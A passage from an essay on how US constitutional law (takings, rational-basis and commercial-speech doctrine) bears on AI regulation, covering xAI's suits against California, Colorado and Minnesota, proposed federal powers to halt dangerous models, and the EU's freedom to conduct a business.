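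*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality". A shopkeeper wanted to enlarge her store and pave its car park. The city asked her to give up land along a creek, partly to reduce flooding, and a strip for a cycle path, to reduce traffic. Both demands had some connection with her plans, but the city had not shown that the path would offset the extra traffic from her store. It also had not shown why the land by the creek needed to be public, when keeping it unbuilt would have prevented flooding just as well.

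If Congress offered frontier developers limited liability only on certain conditions, a requirement to support the government's AI policy in public would be very hard to defend after the 2013 ruling. A requirement to insure against the harm a developer's owners would otherwise leave unpaid would be easier to defend, because it is obviously connected to the benefit and Congress could fit the amount of cover to the size of the risk. The insurance condition probably would not have to pass the tests in *Nollan* and *Dolan*, because they protect people from having to give up a constitutional right, and nobody has a constitutional right to run a dangerous business uninsured.

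### Why companies talk about speech and property

In the early twentieth century, American courts often treated freedom to run a business as a constitutional right. *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the best-known example, struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in 1937. Since then, courts have generally upheld laws regulating business if they have a rational basis, meaning that a legislature could have believed the law would serve a legitimate purpose.

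The test is very lenient. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court thought the law might be wasteful in many cases, but it was enough that legislators might have believed it would encourage eye examinations. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court said a challenger has to rule out every conceivable justification for a law, including ones the legislature never considered.

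If a statute allowed it, a regulator who thought the $300m precautions in the earlier example had a 70 per cent chance of working could therefore impose them on any business, whether it was a company with limited liability or a sole trader who had pledged her whole fortune. The critic's fifth step matters to legislators deciding whether a rule is fair, but American courts usually recognise no full liberty claim that it could weaken.

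A company has a better chance of defeating a rule in court if it can present the rule as a restriction on speech or a seizure of property. In speech cases, the result often depends on which legal test the court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | Nothing, if some legitimate reason is conceivable |
| *Zauderer* | Plain factual disclosures to customers | A reasonable connection with its purpose, and no undue burden |
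| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without restricting more than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws aimed at the content of other speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

### xAI against California

Musk's company xAI has used both kinds of argument against a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and whether it contained personal information. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to suspend the law while the case continued. (LLC stands for limited liability company.)

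xAI's property claim was that its choice of data is a trade secret. A secret is worthless once everyone knows it, so forcing a company to publish one would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI relied partly on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under this rule. But the Court also held in that case that there was no taking when a pesticide maker submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it. xAI replied that it had begun investing in its data in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill. That is a fair complaint about older models, but less so about models it has trained since the law passed.

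xAI also argued that the law compelled it to speak, that the court should apply strict scrutiny, and that words such as "dataset" were too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without going to court. This makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody could comply without revealing trade secrets.

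The judge took the speech claim more seriously. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

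In 2024, X Corp., Musk's social media company, had more success against a different California disclosure law, which required it to report how it dealt with several kinds of controversial content. According to Midpage's summary, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the reports were not commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applied. A law requiring developers to publish safety test results would probably be more like AB 2013, since customers could use the results to compare products, while one requiring their opinions on whether AI might destroy humanity would be closer to the law X Corp. defeated.

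Limited liability seems to have played no part in xAI's case. The company's motion does not cite *Citizens United* or *Hobby Lobby*, and Judge Bernal's reasons would apply equally to a sole trader. California also had little reason to raise the issue, because the harm at stake was customers knowing too little about a model's training data, not a disaster that the developer couldn't pay for.

One of xAI's arguments could help the critic, though. The company cites the principle that individual owners should not have to bear burdens that in fairness belong to the public. Limited liability also burdens a few individuals, those a company injures and can't compensate, for the sake of a public benefit. The constitutional rule does not protect them, because it covers property the government takes, not losses from private accidents. But a company that appeals to this principle in court is in an awkward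 position if it would object to applying it to its own victims.

xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supported California. According to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its July brief argued that the public needs to know more about these systems and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

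### Colorado and Minnesota

In April 2026 xAI also sued over a Colorado law that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. The company claimed that building a model is an "expressive act", as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* puts it, and that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses. It objected that Colorado was regulating business in other states, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

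No judge has ruled on xAI's claims. xAI and the state's attorney general agreed to postpone the dispute, and a magistrate judge approved their agreement on 27 April (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on the detailed rules (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

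In July xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on 4 September the court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed, and the company has appealed. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company here too.

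Neither law targets catastrophes. A large developer could usually pay for the harm that one discriminatory decision or one fake image causes, so even by the critic's reasoning, limited liability would hardly weaken xAI's objections. But if a court accepted that building a model is an expressive act, developers could use the same claim against rules about testing models or stopping their training. That would give them something close to a full liberty claim, and the critic's argument would become relevant in court.

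### Powers to halt a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026 with four other sponsors. The bill would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also require reviews by independent organisations and plans for managing severe risks.

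In mid-September the legislation was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a vote in December. Trahan's office said the legislation would override AB 2013, so Congress could end xAI's dispute with California before the courts do.

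Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, the AEGIS bill. It would allow a halt only if a model posed an imminent threat of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for the halt, and only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order it. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic cut off access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July because of American export controls.

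Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Critics consider the 50-death threshold too high. At $13m a life, however, 50 deaths come to $650m, which the richest developers could easily pay. The draft bill would therefore allow a halt well before damages exceeded what those developers own.

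The word "imminent", which appears in both proposals, is the more serious restriction. The virus researchers in the earlier example would cause 1,000 deaths a year on average, yet on any day they could truthfully say that no disaster was about to happen. A power to halt a model in an emergency can't replace rules that reduce such a risk every year.

Anthropic's draft is still only a proposal from a company it would regulate. The Senate is preparing a third version. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, Stan reports.

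If a developer challenged a halt as a restriction on speech and a court applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. The developer could propose that it be allowed to continue and pay for any harm it causes. The government could answer that damages are too weak a deterrent when the company can't pay them. This is the substitution argument, and a court could accept it without deciding that companies give up any rights in return for limited liability.

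### Freedom to conduct a business in Europe

European companies can challenge a safety rule under Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business, without having to describe the rule as censorship or seizure. This right is weak by the Charter's standards. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let rivals use short extracts for news and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. The court said that governments may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest. But under Article 52 a limit must still be proportionate, so a judge can ask whether a milder rule would have achieved the same result. A developer that asked a European court to let it pay damages instead of following a safety rule would therefore have to explain where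 the money would come from. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it acknowledged that the law would restrict the freedom to conduct a business and argued that the restrictions were proportionate.
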